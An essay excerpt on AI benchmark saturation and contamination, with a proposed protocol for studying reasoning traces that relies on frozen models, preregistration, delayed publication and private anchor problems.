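A private set can stop being useful even if nobody leaks it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sets of test questions and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a set saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest any model has achieved on it.

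Their index compares the best model's score with the fifth-best model's, allowing for the size of the test:

error of a score = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ √number of questions)

relative gap = (best score − fifth score) ÷ √(error of best² + error of fifth²)

saturation index = exp(−relative gap²)

The index falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the expected error. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 80%, the index is 0.67 for a test with 100 questions and 0.02 for one with 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 sets reached that level.

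The result for private sets is weak because there were only four of them. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public sets, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of 0.11, so a simple count could not have shown a significant benefit from privacy. The categories are also sensitive to how the formula treats test size. Removing the square root around the number of questions left only 18% of the sets in the same category, although their ranking stayed similar.

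The finding provides very little evidence about contamination. Models can saturate a private set by becoming good at the task, even if they have never seen the problems. A public set can be contaminated without being saturated, if some models have memorised more of it than others. The study didn't test whether models recalled answers from either kind of set, so it provides no evidence that private sets leak, or that public sets are as safe as private ones for a study of recall.

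Saturation is still a practical concern, since models make few errors on problems that are easy for them. Akhtar and colleagues found that sets written by experts tended to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age. They recommend refreshing sets regularly, rotating hidden portions and deciding in advance when to retire a set. A study of reasoning could replace its problems once a pilot run produces too few errors in the traces.

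### A protocol for process studies

A research group could combine the strengths of rolling and private sets as follows.

**1. Freezing the models.** The first step is to choose the models before the new problems exist, save the weights or use fixed snapshots, and then check that each model works as intended. MathArena found that early hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss models ignored the reasoning-effort setting and always used medium. It noticed only because it couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 performed poorly on one hard set until the team turned on a setting that the software warned against using. Mistakes like these could change how often a model makes errors, and a team that discovers them after the exam may be tempted to keep whichever run looks better.

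The team should register its analysis by posting a dated plan that defines a silent correction, names the autorater, and states how the team will match problems and when it will stop collecting data. With a rolling set, the team can do this before anyone has written the next edition, so it can't have tailored the plan to the results. The plan should also say what the team will do if an edition is late, missing or built with a new pipeline.

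**3. The team should collect the traces on the day the problems are released.** New models often have software faults in their first days, but a model chosen weeks earlier should be running properly by then. The team should run the old problems on the same day and save every response, including failed requests and retries. Dekoninck and colleagues found that excessive retries can raise or lower scores.

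**4. Delayed publication of problems and traces.** If the team wrote its own problems, it can publish a hash of the file containing the problems and solutions on the day of the test, so that anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. A six-month delay before releasing the file would leave time to test several new models. The team should then release the problems, solutions, traces and labels together, so that others can check each claimed correction. Delaying publication makes little sense for problems from public contests, but the team should still release its traces and labels.

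**5. The team should keep a fixed set of anchor problems.** Every model attempts these alongside the new edition, which helps researchers compare models that attempted different editions. Suppose model X solves 60% of the anchors and 50% of the March problems, while model Y solves 60% of the anchors and 35% of the October problems. The two models did equally well on the anchors, so the October problems were probably harder. The team should then compare silent-correction rates only among problems of similar difficulty.

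MathArena links its editions through shared models instead of shared problems. If the same models attempted two editions, their results put both sets of questions on one scale. MathArena does this with a form of item response theory that multiplies the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty by how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When Dekoninck and colleagues removed a model's score on one set and predicted it from the remaining results, the prediction was off by 5.5 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to detect a much harder edition, but not a small change in difficulty.

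Shared models can also hide recall. If most of them have memorised answers from an old edition, the difficulty estimates will include the effect of recall and make that edition's questions seem easy. Anchor problems avoid this only if none of the models has seen them, so the team has to keep them private. It should run them on its own machines where possible and replace only a few each year, so that each version overlaps with the one before.

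The anchors can also reveal changes in how a model is hosted or how the autorater labels traces. If a supposedly frozen model suddenly does much worse on the anchors, its host has probably changed something. The team should also save a batch of anchor traces and have each new version of the autorater label them again. If the new version finds twice as many silent corrections in the same traces, a rise in silent corrections on the next edition may come from the autorater rather than the model.
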